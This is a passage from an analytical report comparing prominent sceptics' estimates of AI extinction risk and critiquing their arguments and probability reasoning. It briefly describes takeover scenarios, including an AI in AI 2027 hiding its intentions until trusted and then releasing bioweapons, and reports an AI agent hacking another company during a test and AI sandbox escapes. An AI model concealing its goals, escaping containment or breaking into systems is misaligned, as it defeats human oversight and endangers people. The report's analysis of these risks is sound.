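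Andreessen's argument about wanting addresses only part of the first term, since an AI could cause a disaster by accident. It doesn't address the second term, for which he relies on existing criminal law and on using AI for defence, including against biological attacks. Both would help, but prosecution won't deter someone who is willing to die, and a defence that nearly always works can still fail eventually. If it stopped 99.9% of serious attacks and there were a hundred of them, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 10%. Very few successful attacks would kill everyone, so the risk of extinction might still be tiny. Andreessen claims only that a world full of AI would be much safer than today's, which is a much weaker claim than saying that nothing could go catastrophically wrong.

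The most charitable reading is that his zero refers to the chance of an AI deciding to kill humanity, which is how he describes the danger in the essay. A reader who sees "0%" listed beside other people's estimates would naturally assume it covers much more.

### Baptists, bootleggers and a cult

Much of the essay is about why other people are afraid. Andreessen borrows economists' distinction between Baptists and bootleggers, which comes from Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they believed alcohol was destroying society, while bootleggers welcomed it because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. In the AI debate, he says, the Baptists are the people who truly believe in the danger. The bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if the government protected their companies from start-ups and open-source AI, which anyone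 can copy and modify. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and gives the example of the banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, which he says left the biggest banks larger than before.

This is worth taking seriously as a warning about regulation, because large companies can often afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, noted that Sam Altman had recommended a licensing regime for AI systems above a certain capability, but said he opposed letting big companies write rules only they could meet. A sceptic could fairly ask whether the licences would go mostly to large companies anyway.

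But a bad motive for giving a warning doesn't make the warning false. Andreessen concedes that impugning people's motives isn't enough and that the arguments deserve consideration on their merits. He then gives the category-error argument in a few paragraphs and returns to motives. He suggests that AI developers who warn about the technology are boasting about the importance of their work, that professional AI safety researchers are paid to be doomers, and that "AI risk" has become an apocalyptic cult.

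Andreessen's example of boasting is Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later spoke of his guilt. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann as saying that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Oppenheimer may have been vain, but the bombs worked, and his vanity would have been a poor reason to think they were harmless.

Jacobs is an especially useful critic because he agrees with Andreessen's conclusion. He writes in his notes that he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thinks Andreessen has called people names instead of answering them. That criticism is a little harsh, because Andreessen's claim about wanting is at least an argument. But it is fair about the cult passage, which could be accurate in every detail without making extinction any less likely.

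Andreessen also objects that the fear is unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone. These are good questions, because a prediction of extinction can't be checked in time, and people who make one should say what warning signs they expect first. But the same questions apply to a prediction of safety, and Andreessen doesn't name anything an AI could do that would make him raise his estimate. By the ordinary rules of probability, no evidence can change an estimate of exactly zero.

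### From the manifesto to 2026

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023, he again dismisses extinction, this time without discussing it (Andreessen, 2023). He puts "existential risk" first, just ahead of "sustainability", in a list of names for what he calls a six-decade campaign of demoralisation against technology. He says that he believes in neither utopia nor apocalypse, and that people will always be the masters of technology. He concedes that machines reduce people's choices by making decisions for them, but he thinks the freedom that comes with greater wealth more than makes up for it. He also writes that "we are literally making sand think", though in June he had compared AI to a toaster.

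The manifesto's most serious argument is that slowing AI down will lead to avoidable deaths. Andreessen expects AI to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and much else, and he calls the deaths that result from slowing it down "a form of murder". This argument has some merit. About 60 million people die each year, and if AI could save even a small share of them, a pause would lead to many deaths, which its supporters ought to take into account.

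But the calculation depends heavily on the risk. With eight billion people alive, a one-year pause that cut the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points would save 60 million lives on average, as many as preventing every death for a year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a reduction of 0.075 points would be enough to justify the pause. Andreessen might answer that a pause wouldn't reduce the risk at all, or would only help China. Those objections are reasonable, but they need their own argument. Without one, calling delay murder makes sense only if the risk is already close to zero.

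The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recorded a friendly interview with Andreessen early in 2023. After Patel later offered what Marantz calls respectful counter-arguments, Andreessen blocked him on X.

Andreessen's argument had changed little by the summer of 2025. The summary of *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), a podcast his firm posted that August, still describes AI as "best understood as code" and compares the fears about it to the debates over nuclear technology. He had written in the manifesto that excessive caution about nuclear power was perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society during his lifetime. He may be right that this caution did great harm, but the same physics also produced weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people. The history of nuclear technology is a reason to avoid needless fear of reactors, but it doesn't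 justify putting the danger of a new technology at zero.

In April 2026, a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), a summary of another podcast by his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, reported a different argument. He holds that change will come more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect, because the world is messy and has eight billion people in it. This is easier to test than his argument about toasters, since anyone can measure how quickly businesses and governments adopt AI. It is also a fair objection to people who expect extinction by 2030. But it concerns when a disaster might happen, so it can't support an estimate of zero with no deadline. It also fits awkwardly with the manifesto, in which he said that an "intelligence takeoff" was about to expand human capabilities to unimagined heights.

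This may mean he is starting to change his argument. It could just as easily be an extra reason for the same conclusion, or a remark about the economy that he never meant to apply to extinction. He hasn't withdrawn his claim that AI can't want anything.

Andreessen discussed public fears about AI on Joe Rogan's podcast in May 2026. The firm's summary, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), lists mass unemployment, surveillance, censorship and centralised power, but not extinction. According to the summary, Andreessen argued that AI's long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive. Common Dreams contrasted his remarks to Rogan with his claim a month earlier that stories of AI job losses were "all fake" and that a jobs boom was coming.

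On 25 June the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, hosted him for a conversation titled *Beyond P(doom)* (CSIS, 2026). CSIS called it settled that AI would transform the world, which even the people most afraid of AI believe. It did not call the question of extinction settled, as the title might suggest. The organisers wanted to discuss who would bear the costs of economic and social disruption and how to make the losses from it "survivable". His firm's account of the event, also titled *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), covers productivity, competition with China, export controls, energy and defence, and the main dangers he warns of are regulation and other obstacles to progress. Neither description mentions extinction, though he may have raised it in passing.

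He doesn't appear to have responded publicly to Coxon's resignation or Hubinger's estimate that September. Following his 2023 essay, he could have called both men Baptists. Coxon left before his shares vested, so he would be hard to cast as a bootlegger. Andreessen may consider the question closed or now find it awkward, or he may have posted a reply on X that went unnoticed. There is no record of anyone asking him for a new number, so he hasn't refused to give one. His public estimate remains zero, but he seems to have done little since 2023 to defend it.

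### His interests, and another investor's asteroid

Andreessen has a large financial stake in AI. He is a co-founder and general partner of Andreessen Horowitz, and Guzman noted in 2023 that AI was central to many of the start-ups he invests in. The podcaster Harry Stebbings said that the firm manages more than $90 billion, according to a transcript reproduced in Versolexis' *Marc Andreessen will a16z go public*. Andreessen has personally announced some of its AI investments, including one in Cognition, which makes software that writes code. Strict rules on AI could reduce the value of such companies. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that AI companies should be free to build as fast and aggressively as they can, and that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers.

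He also sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to CSIS, so his view of the risk could affect American policy.

These facts give him a motive to play down the danger. They don't make him wrong, and if he were, he would die with everyone else. He may also have invested in AI because he already believed it would be good for the world. But in 2023 he proposed that people discount what AI safety researchers say because of who pays them, and by that standard they should discount what he says too.

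Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, has similar interests but has reportedly taken a different position, comparing the risk of hostile AI to that of an asteroid hitting the Earth while treating it as real. If so, he used much the same comparison as LeCun, but not to dismiss the subject. People spend money on the asteroid risk. Astronomers track asteroids, and in 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into one to test whether it could change the asteroid's path. Someone who puts AI in the same class can support a modest amount of safety research and ask for more if the odds get worse, whereas someone who puts the probability at zero has no reason to spend anything on preventing extinction.

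## Steven Pinker: the 2026 exchange with Scott Alexander

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, doesn't seem to have ever published a probability that AI will wipe out humanity, whereas Andreessen put it at zero and LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, September 2026), he stood by his claim that most "doomer scenarios" are preposterous. That implies a very low probability, though "most" means he may take some scenarios more seriously.

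Others have had to guess his estimate from remarks like this. *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI*, a reader's summary of his February 2023 interview with the *Harvard Gazette*, notes that he didn't discuss existential risk. Because Pinker thinks artificial general intelligence, an AI that could do any mental work a person can, is an incoherent idea, the reader infers that he considers the risk very low. The inference is reasonable, but it gives no figure to compare with his later statements.

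### From *Enlightenment Now* to 2023

In the chapter on threats to human survival in *Enlightenment Now*, his 2018 book about human progress, Pinker traced the fear of AI to two mistakes. One was confusing intelligence with motivation. He defined intelligence as the ability to work out how to reach a goal, and argued that having a lot of it doesn't give anyone the goal of conquest. He joked that women are a highly advanced intelligence without this defect. LeCun makes much the same argument about intelligence and motivation.

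The other mistake was to treat intelligence as a "miraculous elixir" that can solve any problem. Pinker sees it as a set of mechanisms, each good at certain problems and dependent on knowledge that must come from testing ideas against the world. He also argued that even an AI that wanted power would be helpless without people's cooperation.

Pinker also replied to stories in which AI kills everyone by accident. In the best known, an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including human bodies. Pinker objected that this requires engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world untested. He said it also requires a machine that can rearrange matter but can't understand a simple request. The point about the engineers is the better one, because a machine could understand exactly what its makers meant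 and still pursue what they had actually trained it to pursue, much as a tax lawyer can know what a law was for and still look for a loophole.

Pinker quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell to show that safety is a normal part of engineering. Russell had said that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" because they just call it building bridges. But Russell considers advanced AI a serious danger, and his point was that AI research ought to treat safety the same way, so the quotation doesn't show that it already does.

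Pinker also warned in the book that people have limited money, brainpower and capacity for anxiety, and that constant talk of doom can make them fatalistic. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, replied that the argument about resources assumes its conclusion, because whether AI risk deserves them depends on how serious it is. Freitas-Groff thought the case for concern was strong enough to justify at least modest spending, even if the probability of catastrophe was small.

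In June 2022 Pinker debated by email whether language models would keep improving as companies made them larger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published part of the debate, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker and Gary Marcus were more impressed by the blunders of OpenAI's GPT-3, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Pinker mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on the post complained that he was still answering a claim the other side doesn't make. The other side's concern was instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, which also underlies Hinton's reply to LeCun.

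In March 2023, Pinker added an argument about method in a statement that the economist Tyler Cowen posted as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He wrote that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and build a long chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". He thought their discussions had become disconnected from evolutionary biology, psychology, the history of technology and real AI.

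This is a sound warning, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If an argument needs six steps to hold, and each has an even chance given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. But if each step has an 80% chance, the conclusion's probability is about 26%. To get below 1% with six steps, Pinker would need them to average less than about 46% each, with no other route to the same disaster. So the number of steps can't by itself make the risk negligible, and Pinker would have to say which steps he doubts and how much.

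### The challenge and the open letters

The 2026 exchange began when social media posts by Pinker annoyed Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. On 20 September Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had spent long enough calling people like him paranoid and preposterous, and should now defend his position in public against someone who would push back. He offered to debate Pinker "anywhere, anytime". In another post that day, he accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy.

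Pinker replied in the magazine *Quillette* on 26 September. He declined the debate, which was to end with an audience vote, writing that such events are a spectator sport that reduces a complicated issue to two sides and rewards clever put-downs. He had taken part in only one, alongside the writer Matt Ridley, and didn't find it edifying even though they won. He said he shared Alexander's liking for bets but thought people should bet on predictions they can check, not on who persuades an audience. He also apologised for any unintended offence and denied calling Alexander names, saying he had attacked an idea and not a person.

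He then listed four arguments against the doom scenarios and described them as his main contribution to the subject, so by his own account he was repeating a case he had already made.

Alexander answered on 6 October. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth but said he hadn't proposed one for that purpose. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable, and wanted to read it back to him on stage and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. But he replied to the four arguments first and left the question of honour until afterwards. Later that month, he addressed a different accusation, that AI companies invent the danger for profit, in the essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026).

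On 23 November Pinker published a second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which *Quillette* estimates takes 52 minutes to read, compared with eight for the first. Four days later he discussed the same subject on a podcast. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, lists topics including whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power and where estimates of the odds of extinction come from.

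Pinker turned down the proposed format but then wrote about the question at greater length than most critics have. He had also defended himself in January 2019, after Phil Torres, who studies existential risk, attacked *Enlightenment Now* in *Salon* and urged readers to search it for errors. The biologist Jerry Coyne published that defence as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019).

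### Is intelligence one thing?

In the September letter, Pinker first argued that doomers imagine intelligence as an amount of power, rising from animals through dull and smart humans to AI and finally to an all-knowing superintelligence. He held that any intelligent system is instead a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. This largely repeats his 2018 argument about the elixir.

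Alexander replied that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass humans. He accepted that progress will level off eventually but saw no reason to expect that to happen just below the human level.

Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 Marcus had found that GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would get such questions right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 answered the trophy question easily. In the *Harvard Gazette* interview, Pinker observed that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted it would "improve exponentially".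 Alexander set these remarks beside a chart of how fast AI has improved since.

The record counts against Pinker because he had treated these mistakes as signs of what language models could never do well. It doesn't refute his claim that intelligence is a mechanism. GPT-6 is a mechanism too, and it could be better than people at nearly everything even if it is worse at some tasks than others.

Alexander's other evidence concerns *g*, the general factor that psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He cited studies that found something similar in rats, primates and birds. He added that the AI models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training. Pinker had already discussed intelligence by email with the writer Richard Hanania, who says in *Pinker on Alignment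 and Intelligence* that he himself brought up the debates about *g*.

A correlation like this doesn't show that intelligence is a single substance. Larger AI models may improve at many tasks together because they have had more training on all of them. That hardly matters for Alexander's argument, because a machine that beats people at most kinds of mental work would be just as powerful if it relied on a thousand separate skills.

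Pinker's point about experiments is stronger. Alexander offered the Navier–Stokes result as a sign of how far AI has come, but a mathematician can settle a question like that without a laboratory. Designing a new disease requires experiments, because living things are too complicated to predict from theory alone. The need to experiment would slow down an AI that wanted to kill everyone, which makes sudden takeovers less believable. It would not stop an AI that had laboratories and several years to use them.

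Pinker repeated the argument in November. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins (2026) scored the two men's essays in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. Robbins gave Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, a word he had also used eight years earlier, but took back half a point for length.

### Goals, and the need for people

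The two men also disagree about where an AI's goals would come from. Robbins reports Alexander's view that a machine can end up with goals its builders never intended. This answers Pinker's 2018 argument more directly than a claim about ambition would, because it doesn't depend on a male urge to dominate. It requires only a training process that rewards something slightly different from what the builders wanted, as happened with OpenAI's boat-racing program. Pinker is right to distinguish intelligence from motivation, but the same distinction implies that intelligence alone wouldn't make a machine want what people want.

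According to Robbins, Pinker also regards AI's reliance on people for chips and electricity as a safeguard against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand power over to the machines. Pinker's argument here, too, dates back to *Enlightenment Now*, and he is plainly right about today's systems, because an AI that killed everyone this year would soon lose its power supply.

Alexander had already helped to describe how this could change in *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with the AI Futures Project in 2025. In one ending, a superintelligent AI hides its intentions until its makers think they have made it safe. It helps people cure diseases and end poverty, covers the prairies with factories and solar panels, and eventually releases biological weapons. Pinker opens his November essay with this passage as an example of what he finds hard to believe. The story is elaborate and depends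 on nobody finding out in time, but it does take account of his objection, because the AI doesn't attack until it no longer needs people.

People could keep AI dependent on them by running the power stations and chip factories themselves. But the incentives mostly favor automation, since a factory that needs fewer workers is cheaper to run. Pinker's argument is a good reason for a very low estimate of the risk over the next few years, but it holds over a century only if people keep control of everything an AI would need.

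Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their quarrel suggests. Robbins says that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. Pinker's list of safeguards includes legal liability and payment for harm, and Alexander wants limits on computing power. In 2018 Pinker had put most of his trust in ordinary engineering, so the list is probably the newest part of his case. It doesn't show that he has raised his estimate of extinction risk, because liability deals with harms short of extinction.

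### "Moods with decimal points"

Pinker's November essay cites two of Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, one in five and one in three. He remarks that these estimates make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican presidential nomination in 2028. Robbins quotes him as calling such numbers "moods with decimal points".

This objection has some merit. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on a thousand days can check whether it rained on about 300 of them, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way. Alexander's range is also wide, and he has given no date for it.

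Still, the word "preposterous" also expresses a mood, just without a number. Pinker devoted a chapter of his 2021 book *Rationality* to Bayesian reasoning, in which people hold beliefs with varying degrees of confidence and adjust them as evidence comes in. He could apply this to AI without pretending to be precise, by saying "below one in a thousand" or "below one in twenty". Readers would then know whether he thinks Alexander is exaggerating a small risk or inventing one, and could see whether a later event had changed his estimate.

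Pinker is also careless about a date. He notes that *AI 2027* gave 2027, then about six weeks away, as the most likely year, but that was the most likely year for AI to overtake people. The passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030, so if everyone is still alive at the end of 2027, that will not show that the scenario was wrong about extinction.

None of the four kinds of change fits Pinker. He hasn't moved to a range or a conditional estimate. He never gave a number, so he has none to revise, and refusing to give one now doesn't count as disengagement, especially since he has written more about the question in 2026 than before. His reasons are mostly the same as in 2018, but some of the evidence he offered for them no longer holds. In 2022 and 2023 he could point to a model that failed at simple sums, but those failures were gone by the time he wrote to Alexander. That should have made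 him somewhat less confident, even if he remained far from one in five.

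## Booch, Ng and Narayanan: comparisons and refusals

Pinker won't put a number on the risk of extinction, but Grady Booch made a comparison that readers can convert into one. In December 2023, Booch, who helped create UML, a standard notation for diagrams of programs, likened the risk to all the oxygen in his room moving to a corner.

No law of physics forbids this. Oxygen molecules fly about at random, and if the corner takes up an eighth of the room, each molecule spends about an eighth of its time there. The chance of finding ten molecules there at once is one-eighth multiplied by itself ten times, or about one in a billion. A room of 50 cubic metres contains roughly 2.6 × 10²⁶ oxygen molecules, so the chance of finding them all there at a given moment is about:

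(1/8)^(2.6 × 10²⁶) ≈ 10^(−2.3 × 10²⁶)

Written out, that probability is a decimal point followed by some 230 trillion trillion zeros. Even if the molecules had rearranged themselves a trillion times a second since the Big Bang, the chance that it had happened at least once would have only about 30 fewer zeros.

Booch's figure is far lower than the risk from LeCun's asteroid. It is effectively zero, and evidence would barely change it. Even an event a million times more likely if AI is dangerous than if it is harmless would raise the figure only about a millionfold, leaving it still near zero. Booch presumably didn't mean it literally, and the sensible reading is that he thinks extinction won't happen. To mean it literally, he would have to be just as sure that he hadn't misunderstood AI. Physicists can be that confident about oxygen because they have tested the theory of gases for well over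 a century, but nobody has a comparably tested theory of future AI systems.

No later statement from him about the probability turned up. One widely used list of p(doom) values, with entries from as late as October 2026, still gives only his 2023 comparison. The lack of an update is weak evidence of what he believes now. There is also no record of anyone asking him again, so it doesn't show that he has stopped answering.

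### Andrew Ng: from Mars to one in ten million

Andrew Ng co-founded the deep-learning laboratory Google Brain and the online education company Coursera. In February 2015, he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, and he said in an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he saw no way to work on it productively yet. He used the comparison again at a conference in March 2016, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016).

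Ng's Splinter interview is remembered for his Mars comparison, but he also said he saw no "realistic path" from the software he and his colleagues were writing to software that would turn evil. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. As an example, he said the machine translation systems of the time had read more English and Chinese than anyone could in a lifetime, yet translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it.

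That example is out of date. Even LeCun, who considers language models a dead end, now calls them superhuman at translation. The Mars comparison has a different weakness. A colony would fill up slowly, so its inhabitants would notice in time to respond, and people who fear AI doubt that they would get the same warning.

A week after the Statement on AI Risk, Ng (2023) returned to the subject in *Existential Risk?*, a letter to readers of his newsletter, *The Batch*. He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He recommended Andreessen's new essay, though he was more worried than Andreessen about jobs. But he respected Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the statement, and felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind. He promised to talk to people who took the risk seriously and report back.

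One of them was Hinton. Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* describes their public conversation that June. They discussed the need for AI researchers to agree on the main dangers, as climate scientists had on global warming. Hinton warned that as long as researchers disagree, others can pick whichever opinion suits them. He also wanted the field to settle whether chatbots understand what they say, and he thought they did to some extent. The article gives no probability of extinction from either man.

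Around Halloween, Ng wrote in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that the people he had consulted worried about someone using AI to make a bioweapon, or about AI wiping out humanity inadvertently, as people have wiped out other species. He found their arguments "frustratingly vague" and thought they amounted to saying that it could happen. He added that he couldn't prove it wouldn't, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to kill everyone.

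He deserves some credit for announcing an inquiry, carrying it out and publishing the result, which few other critics have done. His complaint about vagueness is also fair for many accounts of how AI might kill everyone. But the question was how likely extinction is, and nobody had asked him for a proof. He tried to answer that question in December.

### Ng's calculation

In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), prepared for a meeting on 6 December, Ng estimated the chance of an AI takeover that leads to extinction within 100 years. Ng divided it into three steps. One of the world's top AI systems would have to adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, which he put below 0.1%. Other leading systems would have to fail to spot it and stop it, which he put below 1%. And it would have to gain the means to kill everyone, perhaps through nuclear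 weapons, for which he also gave less than 1%. Multiplying these gives:

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or one in ten million

This is a tenth of Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable, and said he was illustrating a method. But he still believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small", so the number is partly an example and partly an estimate. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, repeats it without these qualifications as the odds Ng gave the Senate.

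Showing the steps was useful because readers can see where they disagree. The multiplication works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. An AI capable of hiding its intentions from every other leading system would probably also be better than most at getting hold of weapons. The other systems might also fail to raise the alarm if developers had trained them the same way and given them the same flaw. If someone accepts Ng's 0.1% for the first step but gives each later step an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the result is one in 4,000, which is 2,500 times his figure. That is still near zero, and getting above 1% with the same even chances would require a probability of more than 4% for the first step.

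So most of the disagreement is about the first step. Ng's 0.1% has to cover every top AI system for a century, and if companies released ten a year, the average chance for each would have to be below one in a million. Ng argued that advanced AI is already smart enough to know that people want it to obey the law and avoid harm. But an AI can know what people want without doing it, an objection that also applies to Pinker's reply to the paperclip story. In July 2026, OpenAI's agent hacked another company during a test, even though it very likely had the knowledge Ng described. That is some evidence against his reason for thinking the first step so unlikely.

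Ng also named something that would worry him, which Andreessen has never done. He expected drug companies to start producing many new cures quickly and cheaply before AI made it easy for terrorists to build a bioweapon. Those cures would give people some warning of a biological attack, but not of an AI takeover. He also wanted the government to pay scientists to work out the steps leading to each possible disaster and estimate the odds.

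### Ng on laws and motives, 2023 to 2026

Much of what Ng has said about extinction since 2023 is about regulation. In October 2023 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which didn't fit a big-tech conspiracy. Ng's claim could be true of some companies without explaining much about why Hinton or Bengio is afraid.

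Ng has a financial interest of his own. In the Halloween letter, he complained that talk of extinction was scaring students away from AI. The students he had in mind were taking courses designed by a company in which his investment firm, AI Fund, has a stake.

In 2024 Ng campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it that September. Ng's main objection, which he had already made to the Senate, was that governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology alone. He had compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a weapon, and argued that it makes sense to regulate the weapon. By his definition, a system still being tested in a company's data centre counted as technology. But OpenAI's agent was at that stage when it broke into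 Hugging Face, and a motor still on the workbench can't do anything comparable.

Another of his letters, *The Psychology of AI Doom* in The Batch, circulated in December 2025, but he probably wrote it in 2024 because it refers to the Halloween letter as last year's. In it he again called takeover scenarios closer to science fiction than science and blamed the fear on people who want investment, attention or votes. Research for this report found no statement by him on extinction that firmly dates from 2025.

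Ng still responds publicly to warnings about AI. In August 2026 he appeared in Las Vegas with Hinton and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher. Hinton called the recent escapes from sandboxes "scary". Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that Ng acknowledged the cybersecurity risks but objected to the story that AI is becoming a separate species that could take over the world. On 17 September, nine days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Ng told Bloomberg TV that the extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was stoking them for publicity and to shape regulation. Constantin found that people were imitating Coxon's post but saw no sign of a coordinated campaign.

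Ng has therefore kept the same conclusion for eleven years, and his argument has changed only in part. In 2015 he said both that the danger was too far off and that there was no convincing route to it. He used to talk about hundreds or thousands of years, but his later statements rest mainly on the lack of a plausible path. He has also broadened that claim from the software of the day in 2015 to the next hundred years of AI in 2023.

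In Las Vegas he did give a timeframe, telling Buntz's audience that he saw no plausible path for AI to close people's advantage in context for "many decades". By context he meant what people have absorbed from years of conversations and experience, such as running their own businesses. Many decades is much shorter than the centuries he had in mind when he talked about Mars, but he was encouraging young people about their careers and wasn't discussing extinction, so this isn't a revision.

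### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the numbers

Ng wanted government scientists to produce better estimates. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student, think governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates at all. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) starts from the principle that a state owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, which an unfounded estimate doesn't provide. They don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts for their own purposes.

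Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form what forecasters call a reference class. Even an unusual political event, such as a country leaving the eurozone, resembles other broken agreements. People have tried to use animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can learn nothing from these about whether anyone will develop superintelligence or lose control of it.

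A good theory can make up for a lack of recorded cases. Nobody has recorded a giant asteroid impact, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming. AI has no equivalent theory, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on how people govern them. This is a problem for the critics too, because LeCun and Booch both compared AI to events whose odds scientists can calculate, and so expressed more confidence than the subject allows.

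That leaves judgement, which might be worth trusting if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show this for extinction, and support the point with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows it too, but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every rare danger. They forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If ε is the lowest number the cautious forecaster will give, the number of forecasts needed to tell which of them is better grows roughly as:

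- 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score, or about a hundred million when ε is 1%
- 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, or about a trillion

Both are standard ways to score forecasts. The numbers are so large because the forecasters differ only slightly, and only on the rarest 1% of events, so luck on the other questions outweighs the difference.

The example exaggerates the difficulty. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and by a rough calculation the test would need only about a hundred thousand questions under the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. An organisation willing to wait for the results could run that test. It would show who overestimates the probability of rare events in general, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that skill at forecasting rare earthquakes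 or coups may not carry over to AI.

They also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages higher estimates, since it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. They leave aside the reasons forecasters might guess too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. That rule is defensible in politics, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

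### Can policy do without an estimate?

Some replies missed the essay's argument. Within days, *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates, attributed the essay to a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree that people can give probabilities to unique events, and that they object to the lack of evidence behind estimates of existential risk from AI. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, makes a similar point about evidence. Extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that figure would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about.

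*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defended the use of probabilities in policy. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, argued that numbers make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as test results and economic effects, but they deny that success in predicting those shows any skill at forecasting extinction.

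The harder objection is that a government can't avoid taking a position. Suppose a safety measure would cost $80 billion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million, the measure is worth its cost whenever the risk is above one in 10,000. A government that accepts those figures and rejects the measure is acting as if the risk were lower than that. It therefore has to judge whether the risk is above or below one in 10,000, even if it can't estimate the risk precisely.

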